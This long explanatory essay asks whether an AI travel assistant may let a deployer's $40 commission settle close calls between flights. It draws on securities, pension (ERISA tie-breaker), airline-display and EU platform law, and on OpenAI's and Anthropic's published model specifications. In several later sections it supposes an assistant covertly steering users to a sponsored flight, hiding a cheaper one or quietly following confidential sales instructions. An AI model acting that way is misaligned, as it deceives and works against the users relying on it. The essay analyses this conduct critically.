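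The SEC considers some incentives too strong to leave to a firm's judgment. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to eliminate time-limited sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to specific securities. Brokers may keep ordinary commissions if they disclose them and take steps to reduce their effect on individual salespeople. Customers can't waive the rule's protections, so a broker can't avoid its obligations by getting their consent.

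The rule is still in force. In May 2026 the SEC asked to renew approval for the rule's paperwork requirements, which apply to about 2,183 broker-dealers, according to PRIA's *SEC Seeks to Extend Best-Interest Advice Rule for Brokers* (2026). RegEd's *Securities Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the SEC also issued a risk alert in June about investment advisers' economic conflicts of interest.

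### Commissions in Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further by removing much of the temptation. Since the end of 2012, firms that advise individuals on retail investments have generally been barred from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend, so clients pay for the advice instead. An adviser choosing between two outside funds then earns no commission from either, although a firm that also recommends its own funds can still profit from them.

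The European Union applies a similar ban only to portfolio managers and to advisers who present themselves as independent. Under its MiFID II directive, other advisers may keep a commission if it improves the quality of the service and doesn't stop them from acting in the client's best interest. Such an adviser could therefore let a commission decide a tie, at least where they can point to some benefit that the payment funds. Neither the EU rules nor the ban described above applies to advice about flights.

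### Does an AI adviser owe this duty?

A program is not a legal person, so any duty of loyalty for its advice would fall on a company. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

SEC staff guidance from 2017 confirms that automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, owe the same fiduciary duty as human ones if they are registered under the Advisers Act. A case against Charles Schwab shows how a deployer's profit can influence an automated recommendation. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee, but it held part of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that Schwab had presented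 the cash share as the result of careful portfolio design without disclosing that it had set the share partly to make money. Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. In 2022 its subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. Because how much cash to hold looks like a matter of judgment, clients had little chance of noticing that Schwab's revenue had influenced it.

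In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule specifically for such technology. Brokers and advisers would have had to check whether a system that guides investors took the firm's interest into account. If it did, and this placed the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. A model trained on the score described earlier, with *w* at 0.05, would have met the first condition because the score includes revenue. But a firm whose model used revenue only to settle true ties could have argued that it never placed its interest ahead of the investor's. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the general duties described above still govern these systems.

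Outside finance, a deployer may owe no duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, decided in August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered a comparable relationship, that of car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. The court held that the dealers were not the customers' fiduciaries, because they were selling cars in their own interest and had not undertaken to put that interest aside. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was 55% of the total charge for his loan.

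A travel site looks more like the car dealer than like a trustee, but its assistant may not sound like a dealer. If the assistant tells the user "I'll find whatever is best for you", that statement comes closer to an undertaking of loyalty than a list of fares does. It is uncertain whether a court would treat it as one, and the site's terms of use would probably disclaim it.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for filling this kind of gap by statute. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he proposes that online companies should owe duties to users who entrust them with personal data, much as doctors and lawyers do. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, since companies could still earn money from advertising, but they could not win people's trust and then use their data against them. Under this narrower duty of loyalty, a deployer would probably be allowed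 to break ties in its own favour if it told users so, but not to use a person's chats to work out when they were too tired to compare prices.

Lina Khan and David Pozen reply in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the comparison with doctors fails because a doctor's income does not normally depend on selling patients' attention to advertisers. They also point out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They argue that duties to users would divide the directors' loyalties and might distract lawmakers from changing the business model itself. Balkin answered in 2020 that directors must obey the law while serving shareholders, and that a duty to users would be part of the law. Banks with trust departments have shareholders and still owe strict duties to beneficiaries, which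 suggests that he is right on this point. The bank comparison is less useful for answering the objection about the business model, because clients pay those banks directly to act as trustees.

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out a procedure for designing AI systems for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate some of their work. The designer first studies the setting in which the system will operate, then identifies the people it is supposed to serve (its principals) and works out what is in their best interests. After these steps, the designer builds the system to be loyal to those interests and suitably careful in pursuing them.

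If the travel site's designer counts the user as the only principal, the sole-interest rule means setting *w* to zero in the training score, so the $40 plays no part. The best-interest rule is harder to translate because it lets revenue count only when the flights are equally good for the user, and no positive *w* achieves that. Lowering *w* would only shrink the gap that the commission can override. The designer would have to make the model compare the flights for the user first and consider revenue only afterwards, if at all.

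## Legal rules written for ties and rankings

US pension law already has a rule that works in this order. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans and holds the fiduciaries who manage them to a form of the sole-interest rule, with the plan's members as the beneficiaries. But under the "tie-breaker", a fiduciary who finds two investments equally good for the plan may choose between them to benefit someone outside it, such as workers who would get jobs from a building project. The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, has rewritten the test several times and in November 2026 proposed to abolish it.

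### The 1994 bulletin

Ian Lanoff, one of the first heads of the Department of Labor's benefits office, wrote in 1980 that fiduciaries could consider only economic factors when choosing investments, and that those who excluded investments for other reasons would be acting "at their peril". Over the following years the Department took a less strict position in letters to trustees, companies and unions, and its *Interpretive Bulletin Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) brought the guidance in those letters together.

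The bulletin covers investments that a fiduciary chooses partly for a "collateral benefit", an economic benefit other than the plan's own return. The fiduciary may let that benefit decide the choice only if the investment's expected return is commensurate with that of available alternatives of similar risk, and the investment suits the plan in other respects, such as diversification. A fiduciary who accepts a lower expected return or more risk to secure the collateral benefit violates ERISA. The Department reasons that every investment makes the plan forgo another, so choosing the worse of two is imprudent however much good it does elsewhere.

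Some of the letters bear directly on AI advisers. In 1988 a company and a union wanted to recommend investments for up to 5% of each year's contributions, choosing ones that would also benefit union members. The Department accepted the plan because the investment managers kept exclusive discretion and had to seek the highest total return over the long term. A system prompt that encourages a model to favour certain airlines is roughly this kind of recommendation, but the model is much less certain to reject it when it should.

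In letters from 1982 and 1985, the Department refused to let a plan count higher contributions, or any other collateral benefit, as part of an investment's return. The plan could compare investments only on their actual return. A travel site might argue that Flight B is better for users because the site's $40 commission pays for a free assistant. By the Department's logic, the site would have to ignore that benefit when comparing the flights.

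The bulletin had critics from the start. Congress's Joint Economic Committee objected in *Economically Targeted Investments* (1995) that a fiduciary who invests intending to benefit outsiders no longer has undivided loyalty to the members. Like Galoob and Leib's view of loyalty, this objection applies even if the plan loses nothing. Zelinsky's law review article *ETI, Phone the Department of Labor* (1995) called the policy a reincarnation of industrial policy.

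### "Unable to distinguish" and "equally serve"

The Department replaced the bulletin in 2008 and again in 2015, keeping the basic test both times. By 2015 it had decided that the 2008 version "unduly discouraged" fiduciaries from considering collateral benefits and environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors (Department of Labor, 2015).

In 2020 the Department of Labor moved the test into a binding regulation, *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments*, and narrowed it. Fiduciaries had to decide on "pecuniary" factors alone unless they were "unable to distinguish" the options on those factors. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the regulation's definition of a pecuniary factor as one that the fiduciary prudently expects to have a material effect on risk or return over an appropriate period. The draft was stricter and required the options to be "economically indistinguishable"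 before other factors could decide, according to *DOL Regulation on Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments*.

The 2020 rule required a fiduciary who broke a tie to write down why pecuniary factors had not settled the choice, how the chosen investment compared with the alternatives, and how the deciding factor was consistent with the members' financial interests.

The rule took effect in January 2021, and in March the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022) then replaced it. To treat competing investments as tied, a fiduciary now has to conclude prudently that they "equally serve the financial interests of the plan", as the regulation is quoted in Covington's *DOL’s New Rule on ERISA Investment Duties and Its Relationship to ESG* (2022). The new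 rule kept the bar on accepting lower returns or greater risk but removed the requirement for a special written record, leaving only the general duty to document a plan's affairs. The Department had also proposed requiring some plans to tell their members which collateral considerations had broken a tie, but it left this out of the final rule.

The change of wording matters because the 2020 test depends on whether the fiduciary can distinguish the options, while the 2022 test depends on how well they serve the plan. The 2020 test is harder to meet for options that differ in kind. Anyone can distinguish a bond fund from a property fund on financial grounds, yet the two might serve a particular plan equally well.

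When estimates are noisy, the 2020 test may be easier to meet than the other test. Suppose again that Flight A looks $10 better, with a standard error of $50. An adviser could truthfully report that it is unable to distinguish the flights, and it could report this more often if it knew less about the user. It would have more trouble concluding that the flights serve the user equally well, since its own best estimate is that they don't. In pension law, the duty of prudence limits this abuse because a fiduciary can't rely on ignorance that a reasonable inquiry would have cured, but a travel site has no such duty unless someone imposes one.

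### The states' lawsuit and the proposal of November 2026

Twenty-five states challenged the 2022 rule in a Texas federal court in January 2023. Two months later Congress voted to rescind it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, but President Biden vetoed the measure (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). The district court upheld the rule that September, relying on Chevron deference, the doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court to reconsider.

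The judge upheld the rule again in *Utah v. Micone* (2025), this time finding the tie-breaker consistent with the statute without deferring to the Department. He noted that the Department had never forbidden fiduciaries to consider nonfinancial benefits when choosing between equal options. But in May 2025 the government told the appeals court that it would replace the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Abandons Biden’s 401(k) ESG Investing Rule on Appeal* (2025).

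The draft replacement appeared on 24 November 2026. It would delete the tie-breaker and a provision that lets employers consider workers' preferences when choosing a plan's funds. According to AiSeek's summary of the proposal, *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), the Department thinks that the tie-breaker does not fit the best reading of ERISA and that fiduciaries could use it to disguise personal preferences. The proposal would require fiduciaries to ignore collateral factors at every stage of a decision.

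The Department says loyalty has always required this. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) objects that this framing lets the Department avoid arguing for a new policy. The objection seems fair, because the Department had endorsed some form of the tie-breaker under presidents of both parties since 1994. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the 2022 rule still applies.

### Benefits to others, and the fiduciary's own profit

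The tie-breaker is a poor precedent for a deployer's own commission, because the collateral benefits in the bulletins and rules go to people other than the fiduciary, such as local workers, or to society at large. The fiduciary's own profit falls under a separate part of ERISA, section 406, which PLANSPONSOR's *Interpreting Prudence and Loyalty Under ERISA* describes as a set of complex rules against self-dealing. The 1994 bulletin expressly left those rules aside.

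Section 406 forbids a fiduciary to deal with the plan's assets in its own interest, or to take a personal payment from anyone dealing with the plan in a transaction that involves those assets. Neither ban makes an exception for ties. If two funds were identical and one paid the fiduciary to choose it, taking the payment would still be unlawful unless an exemption applied. One exemption lets advisers on retirement accounts receive commissions if they give advice in the client's best interest and meet other conditions.

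Suppose Flight B uses a newer aircraft that burns less fuel. If ERISA's tie-breaker applied to travel and both flights served the client equally well, a human agent could recommend Flight B because it burns less fuel, but not because of the $40.

A thorough comparison does not remove a conflict of interest. Employees sued American Airlines over their retirement plan, which used the investment manager BlackRock. BlackRock was also a large shareholder in the airline and one of its lenders. The district court accepted that the plan's fiduciaries had followed a prudent process, with a layer of review that it said few large plans replicate, according to Chambers' *Court Finds American Airlines Liable for Breach of Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*. In January 2025, it still found that they had breached the duty of loyalty by letting the airline's corporate interests influence how they ran the plan. The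 court later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss.

### The objection that ties almost never happen

When the Department wrote the 2020 rule, it expected ties to be "rare". Two funds nearly always differ in fees, holdings or risk, and an analyst who looks hard enough will usually find a reason to prefer one. On this view, a fiduciary who reports many ties probably hasn't compared the funds carefully. The tie-breaker is then at best useless, and at worst an excuse for a fiduciary to choose a fund they wanted all along.

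Mercer's *DOL finalizes rule on selecting plan investments* reports the Department's reply that the options need not be identical, as long as the fiduciary can't distinguish them. Under the 2022 wording, too, the options can differ, provided they serve the plan equally well. The reply is right about practice. Exact ties are uncommon, but close calls are common because forecasts of returns have errors much larger than the gap between two similar funds.

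But the reply replaces the exact tie with a tie band, and neither rule specifies how wide the band is, so the fiduciary decides. The Department's worry about disguise therefore applies more strongly to the broad version of the test than to the narrow one.

Some opponents reject any such test, however narrow. One argument, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026), is that any exception will lead to more, so the law should prohibit considering anything but retirement benefits.

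As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026) opposes the proposed rule. The group, which campaigns on environmental and social issues as a shareholder, cites the Department's estimate that the proposal would move more than $15 billion out of ESG-related funds, about half of what pension plans hold in them. That estimate is weak evidence of how often fiduciaries break ties, because the proposal makes several changes besides the one to the tie rule. As You Sow also argues that ESG factors affect long-term returns. If so, they belong in the financial comparison itself, and a fiduciary can consider them without a tie.

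A pension manager who can't tell which of two funds is better can often buy some of each, which spreads the risk and makes a tie-breaking rule unnecessary. A traveller has to pick either Flight A or Flight B, so the nearest equivalent for an AI adviser is to present both flights and let the user choose.

### Airline booking screens

In the early 1980s, the order in which computer reservation systems listed flights mattered to airlines. Travel agents booked most flights through these systems, and the largest belonged to airlines, with American owning Sabre and United owning Apollo. An agent entered a route and a date and got back screens with a few flights on each. Busy agents made the large majority of bookings from the first screen, often from the first line.

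The owners used this to their advantage. A system could add a notional penalty to rivals' flights when ranking them, pushing them down the list or onto a later screen. Some airlines paid the owner for better placement, much as Flight B's airline pays the travel site. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. The passenger at the agent's desk normally saw none of this, and the agent might not have noticed it either.

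The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, adopted rules against the practice in 1984, shortly before Congress's deregulation of the industry closed the Board. An airline that owned a system could no longer order flights in the main display by any factor directly or indirectly related to an airline's identity. It had to apply the same criteria to all airlines, disclose the criteria and their weights to anyone who asked, and charge participating airlines without discrimination. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985.

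The rules had no exception for ties. If two flights tied on the published criteria, the system had to order them by something other than which airline they belonged to.

Some display bias remained because owners could choose criteria that looked neutral but also suited their own schedules, such as ranking a connection on a single airline above one that changed airlines. This favours the airline with the biggest network, but passengers may well prefer such connections too, so it is hard to say how much of it was bias. Agents also kept booking the owner's flights more than its schedule seemed to justify, an advantage that became known as the halo effect.

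The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, revised the rules in 1992 and let them lapse in 2004. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and many travellers were booking online. The European Union has had its own code for reservation systems since 1989. In 2016 the Department issued a weaker rule that also covered travel websites, which could not rank flights by airline identity without disclosing it. A site that put Flight B first in its results because the airline pays commission would have had to tell users. It is less clear how the rule would treat an assistant that recommends Flight B in a sentence.

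### Paid rankings at LendEDU

LendEDU was a website that compared student loans and other financial products and told readers its information was objective and unbiased. In February 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that LendEDU sold its rankings and ratings to the companies it covered, giving better positions to lenders that paid more. The FTC also alleged that most of the positive reviews of LendEDU on an outside review site came from its employees and their families and friends. The company and its operators agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how payment affected their rankings.

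The case was about deception, so the FTC, like the SEC in the *Capital Gains* case, did not have to prove harm. Even if two lenders were equally good for a student, the claim of objectivity would have been false if payment had decided which one ranked higher. The same reasoning would apply to a travel assistant that calls its advice unbiased but uses the $40 to settle close calls. A site that made no such claim, or that clearly disclosed the practice, would be in a much stronger position, because the law in this case restricts what a company tells people about its rankings more than how it ranks.

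### Self-preferencing under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates the ranking itself, but only for very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". It grew partly out of the Commission's case against Google for placing its own shopping-comparison service above rivals in search results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

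Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants and applies even if the service presents only one result. A gatekeeper therefore could not escape the ban by having its assistant name one product instead of several.

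The ban would apply to a gatekeeper's assistant that settled ties in favour of the gatekeeper's own hotel-booking service. It would not apply to most travel sites, because few are gatekeepers, although the Commission designated Booking.com as one in 2024. The ban is not aimed at commissions from outside companies. For those, EU consumer law requires a search service to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher position.

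### Defining a tie, a reason and a record

| Rule | When the extra reason may decide | Reason at issue | What the decision-maker must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERISA, 2020 | Financial factors can't separate the options | Benefits to others | Written reasons for each tie |
| ERISA, 2022 | The options equally serve the plan | Benefits to others | General plan records |
| Airline booking systems, 1984 | Never | Airline identity | Ranking criteria and weights, on request |
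| LendEDU settlement, 2020 | No test | Payment by lenders | No false claims about payment |
| Digital Markets Act, 2022 | Never | Ownership by the gatekeeper | Transparent ranking conditions |

Only the ERISA rules had to define a tie, and that definition has been their most contested part. The airline rules and the Digital Markets Act don't need one because they ban a reason for ranking one option above another, whether or not the options are tied. Defining that reason is harder. The Board had to add "indirectly" because an airline's identity can affect a ranking through a proxy, such as the size of its network. A site that promised never to consider its commission would need similar wording, since an instruction to "prefer our partner airlines" would produce much the same recommendations.

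The two approaches also leave different records. A pension fiduciary under the 2020 rule explained each decision separately, which is workable for someone who picks a few funds a year. The airline systems disclosed their ranking method once, and anyone could then check it against the order of flights on the screen. The airline approach suits software that handles a million bookings, but it only works if the software has a list of criteria and weights to disclose. A language model that recommends flights in conversation has no such list, so an outsider would have to learn how it breaks ties from its recommendations.

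## What AI companies' published specifications say

A specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. Each company trains its models to follow its document, though OpenAI says its models do not yet fully do so.

Both documents rank the parties who can give a model instructions. Anthropic calls this the principal hierarchy, and OpenAI calls it the chain of command. In both, the model developer comes first, the deployer second and the user third, so the travel site outranks the traveller. There are good reasons for this ranking. For example, a tutoring company could not run a maths tutor that gave a pupil the full solution as soon as the pupil told it to ignore its instructions. But the ranking also means that the user depends on the limits the model developer places on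 the deployer.

### OpenAI's chain of command

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. **Root** rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them.
2. **System** rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products.
3. **Developer** instructions come from the deployer, usually in the system prompt.
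4. **User** instructions come from the person in the conversation.
5. **Guidelines** are defaults, on matters such as tone, that give way even to hints from the context.

Search results and other tool outputs have no authority by default. The model treats them as information.

OpenAI also assigns its own rules to these levels. Its rules on truthfulness and objectivity are user-level, which means they are defaults that the user or the deployer can override, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults should not change with the mood of a conversation, and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change transparent. This makes sense when the user gives the instruction, but if the travel site gives it in a system prompt, the user never sees the change.

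OpenAI gives deployers broad latitude on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. The theory works best for restrictions that users notice, since someone whose assistant refuses to discuss train travel can go to another site. Steering in close calls is much harder to notice. Even if the assistant treats options within $40 of each other as tied, most users lose nothing, and those who do lose money never find out. A site that steers users this way has little reason to fear a more scrupulous competitor, and it can spend the extra commission on attracting customers.

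### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a way to help models use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

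The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the October 2025 text is still a good guide to who outranks whom. OpenAI has changed some individual rules, however. The rule that a model must control and communicate the side effects of its actions, including spending the user's money, moved from root to user level. If user-level rules still work as they did in 2025, a deployer can now override this rule, which matters for assistants that book flights as well as recommend them.

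Two of the additions could help the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the first as helping users to understand and decide for themselves, which in a close call would favour showing both flights. OpenAI's account of care also mentions professional norms, but these vary by profession. Trustees and brokers, for example, have different ones.

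### Whose revenue the model must ignore

The rule closest to the subject of commissions is "No other objectives", a root rule in the October 2025 version. It forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of large language models. A travel site is not normally such a provider, so the rule doesn't protect the user from the site's interest in the $40. The model may also pursue goals that follow from instructions such as "prefer partner flights".

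OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user on ChatGPT's free plan wondering whether to upgrade. In the accompanying comment, OpenAI tells the model to avoid steering users towards paid options unless doing so clearly fits their goals and circumstances. So if the paid and free plans are about equally good for the user, the model should not push the paid one. A travel site following the same standard would recommend Flight B only if it were clearly better than Flight A.

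Another rule, "Don't have an agenda", forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. Both methods could also tip a close call. But the agenda behind Flight B belongs to the site, so a model that follows the site's instruction could steer the user without breaking this rule.

The next table shows how far the travel site could override other relevant rules in the October 2025 version.

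| Rule | Level | Can the travel site override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take an objective point of view | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not lie, including by leaving out important facts | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Do not quietly apply instructions in a way that misleads the user | Root | No, but it does not apply to instructions marked confidential |
| Give information on money, law and health without definitive professional advice | Developer | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
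| Comply with applicable law | System | No |

The confidentiality exception makes the third rule much weaker than its root status suggests. In OpenAI's example, a deployer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving kilometres, because giving only kilometres would hide the conflict and mislead the user. A travel site could avoid the equivalent duty by adding one line to its system prompt that marks the instruction about partner flights as confidential.

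Applicable law is probably the firmest limit on the list, since neither the site nor the user can waive it. But how much it protects the user depends on the product and country, because laws on undisclosed commissions vary.

### Promises that cover only OpenAI's own products

OpenAI sets stricter limits on itself in ChatGPT than on outside deployers. It promises that customisation in its own consumer products will never override principles above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. The promise therefore covers objectivity and honesty, even though they are only user-level rules. In March 2026 OpenAI described it as a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages. It also described "No other objectives" as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the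 user.

OpenAI encourages outside deployers to follow the same principles but does not require it. It reasons that the principles may not make sense everywhere, and that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a transparent experience. However, a traveller using a booking assistant must suspect that it isn't transparent before they would think to switch.

OpenAI published its advertising principles for ChatGPT in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promises to keep ads separate from answers and not let them influence answers, to base answers on what is most helpful to the user, and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Putting trust "ahead of" revenue would still let revenue settle a tie, as the same wording does in the rule for American brokers. The promise that ads do not influence answers does not allow this, because it applies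 whether or not the options are tied.

These commitments apply less clearly to Sponsored Agents, the conversations that open when a user clicks on certain ads. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, third parties should not be able to introduce biases into ChatGPT that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions where they expect objectivity. A user who has clicked on an ad may no longer expect objectivity.

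AI companies can also earn money from answers without advertising. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT while the merchant paid OpenAI a fee. OpenAI said it would not favour these products in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, it considered whether each one offered Instant Checkout, alongside factors such as price and availability. OpenAI said its aim was to improve the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat is convenient. Still, choosing between these merchants is much like choosing between two resellers of the same airline seat, and one factor that could settle the tie also earned OpenAI money.

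### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic introduced its current style of constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on Claude's character and judgment, and less on ranked rules, than OpenAI's Model Spec does. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision has, if anything, widened this difference.

Anthropic asks Claude to treat a deployer somewhat like a trusted employer. Claude should generally follow instructions that seem restrictive or unusual if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even if unstated. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the deployer gets. A deployer can limit Claude to certain tasks, change its default behaviour, give it a different name and personality, or have it withhold certain facts.

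The deployer cannot turn Claude against the users it serves. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, though not necessarily why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should not manipulate them against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. It should refuse to take part in illegal acts against them, including violations of consumer protection law.

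Deployers also cannot override Claude's honesty rules, which is the biggest difference from the Model Spec on this topic. The rules forbid lies and any false impressions Claude deliberately creates through selective framing or technically true statements. In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a deployer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to say which model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude.

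Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, but the deployer's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. A travel site could therefore ask Claude not to bring up commissions, though it could not have Claude tell a user that none exist.

Anthropic also tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. The exception is that Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its conduct could cause Anthropic. Like OpenAI's revenue rule, this covers the developer's profit but not the deployer's.

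Anthropic's statement on advertising, *Claude is a space to think* (2026), promises that Claude will stay free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that it will not include product placements users didn't ask for. Anthropic wants Claude to help people shop and make bookings, but says the user should initiate these transactions, so that Claude works for the user and not for an advertiser. Anthropic also says it will explain why if it ever changes this policy. The promise concerns Anthropic's own product, so a travel site that builds its assistant on Claude can still earn its $40.

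### Google, xAI, Meta and Amazon

No comparable document from Google, xAI, Meta or Amazon appears to be public. Google has published guidelines for the Gemini app, but they mostly concern harmful content and how the app should serve its own users. xAI has published the system prompts it uses for its chatbot Grok in its own products, but these don't show how Grok should treat an outside company's sales instructions. All four companies have acceptable use policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model but don't specify what the model should do when a customer's profit and a user's interest diverge.

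A traveller using a booking assistant built on one of these companies' models therefore has no published standard to judge it by on this point. The lack of a standard is not evidence that the model would favour the sponsored flight.

### A prompt that is silent about the commission

If the site's system prompt tells the model only to help users find flights, and the model does not know about the commission, then the commission can't lead it to favour Flight B. It still has to settle a close call. OpenAI advises the model to assume that users have fairly typical preferences and to avoid trivial questions, but to ask when their intent is unclear. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant planning a business trip to London assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights, then checks this before booking. By that example, an assistant about to book Flight B should probably check that the earlier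 arrival is worth $15 to the user. Whether an assistant that only recommends flights should ask is left to judgment.

Suppose the search results contain a column showing the $40 commission. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the column has no authority. The model should consider the implicit goals of everyone involved when it interprets instructions, and a travel site plausibly wants its commission, but an implicit goal does not override a user-level default such as objectivity. The Model Spec also bars the model from covertly pursuing a goal that materially affects its answer unless explicitly instructed to. Under these rules, the commission should not decide the recommendation.

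Anthropic's constitution leads to the same answer in fewer steps. Claude should work within the spirit of the deployer's prompt, but it would create a false impression if it presented Flight B as better for the user when it had chosen that flight because of the commission. The constitution also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

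Both documents are less clear about whether a model that chose Flight B on its merits should still mention the commission. OpenAI's test is whether leaving it out would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Some users would discount the recommendation if they knew about the commission, which is a reason to tell them. Others would say the commission changed nothing about the flights or the advice.

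### "Prefer partner flights when comparable"

This prompt is an explicit instruction from the deployer and doesn't obviously conflict with any root rule, so an OpenAI model should follow it. The Model Spec includes a similar example, in which a shop called Acme tells its assistant to steer customers towards Acme's products when they ask about competitors, and the approved reply does so. But Acme's customers know whose products the assistant is selling, while the traveller may think the assistant is comparing airlines impartially.

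The site has told the model which flight to prefer but has not told it to lie about the reason, so the honesty default should still apply. The model should not call Flight B the best choice for the user or hide that Flight A is $15 cheaper. The rule against quietly applying instructions may require more. A user who asks "Which flight is best for me?" and gets the partner's flight is in roughly the same position as the user who asked for miles and got kilometres. On that reading, the model should at least say that it favours partner airlines, unless the site has marked the instruction confidential.

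The preference may leave the user with a false belief about why the assistant chose one flight over the other. A site could object that the preference misleads nobody because it applies only when the flights are comparable, but that is a reasonable argument only about the quality of the flight the user gets. OpenAI's rule refers to instructions that "materially change" the response, and it is unclear whether a change between two nearly equal flights is material.

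In the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 version, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. Many users would probably want to know that a commission had decided a close call. This supports disclosure, but OpenAI also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user would decide as the user's actual decision.

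Claude would probably follow the instruction too. Promoting partners is an ordinary business practice, and the possible harm in a close call is small, so Claude would give the site the benefit of the doubt. It could put Flight B first and state both prices, but it could not imply that Flight B had won an impartial comparison. If the user asked whether the site earned more from Flight B, Claude could decline to answer but could not deny it.

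Neither document defines "comparable". The word is looser than "unable to distinguish" or "equally serve", the tests in American pension law, and a model could read it as a tie band of $2 or $120. OpenAI tells the model to look to the purpose of an instruction, but the purpose here, to earn commissions without driving users away, doesn't imply a particular width. Anthropic's requirement not to work against users is a reason to keep the band narrow, but its presumption of a legitimate business reason gives the site some room to widen it. The site could state a width, which would give both models a much clearer instruction to follow or refuse.

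### "Always prefer partner flights"

This prompt gives much the same result as the previous one for Flights A and B. The results would differ if the sponsored flight were clearly worse, for example if Flight B cost $1,300.

Under OpenAI's ranking, the site's instruction still takes priority over the user's wish for a good fare. But the model can set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake, and the site may not have had an $820 difference in mind when it wrote "always". OpenAI also compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. And unless the site has explicitly told it to conceal Flight A, the model should not leave out a fact as important as a $480 alternative. An honest model could therefore obey the prompt by naming Flight B while making it obvious that the user should probably book Flight A.

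If the site adds "Do not mention cheaper flights", that instruction also overrides the honesty default. The remaining limits are the law, OpenAI's usage policies and its commitment, across all deployments, not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI lists that commitment beside mass surveillance and threats to civic participation, so it is hard to apply to one overpriced flight, though easier to apply to a site that recommends overpriced flights a million times. The October 2025 text does not clearly resolve cases where a deployer profits at the user's expense.

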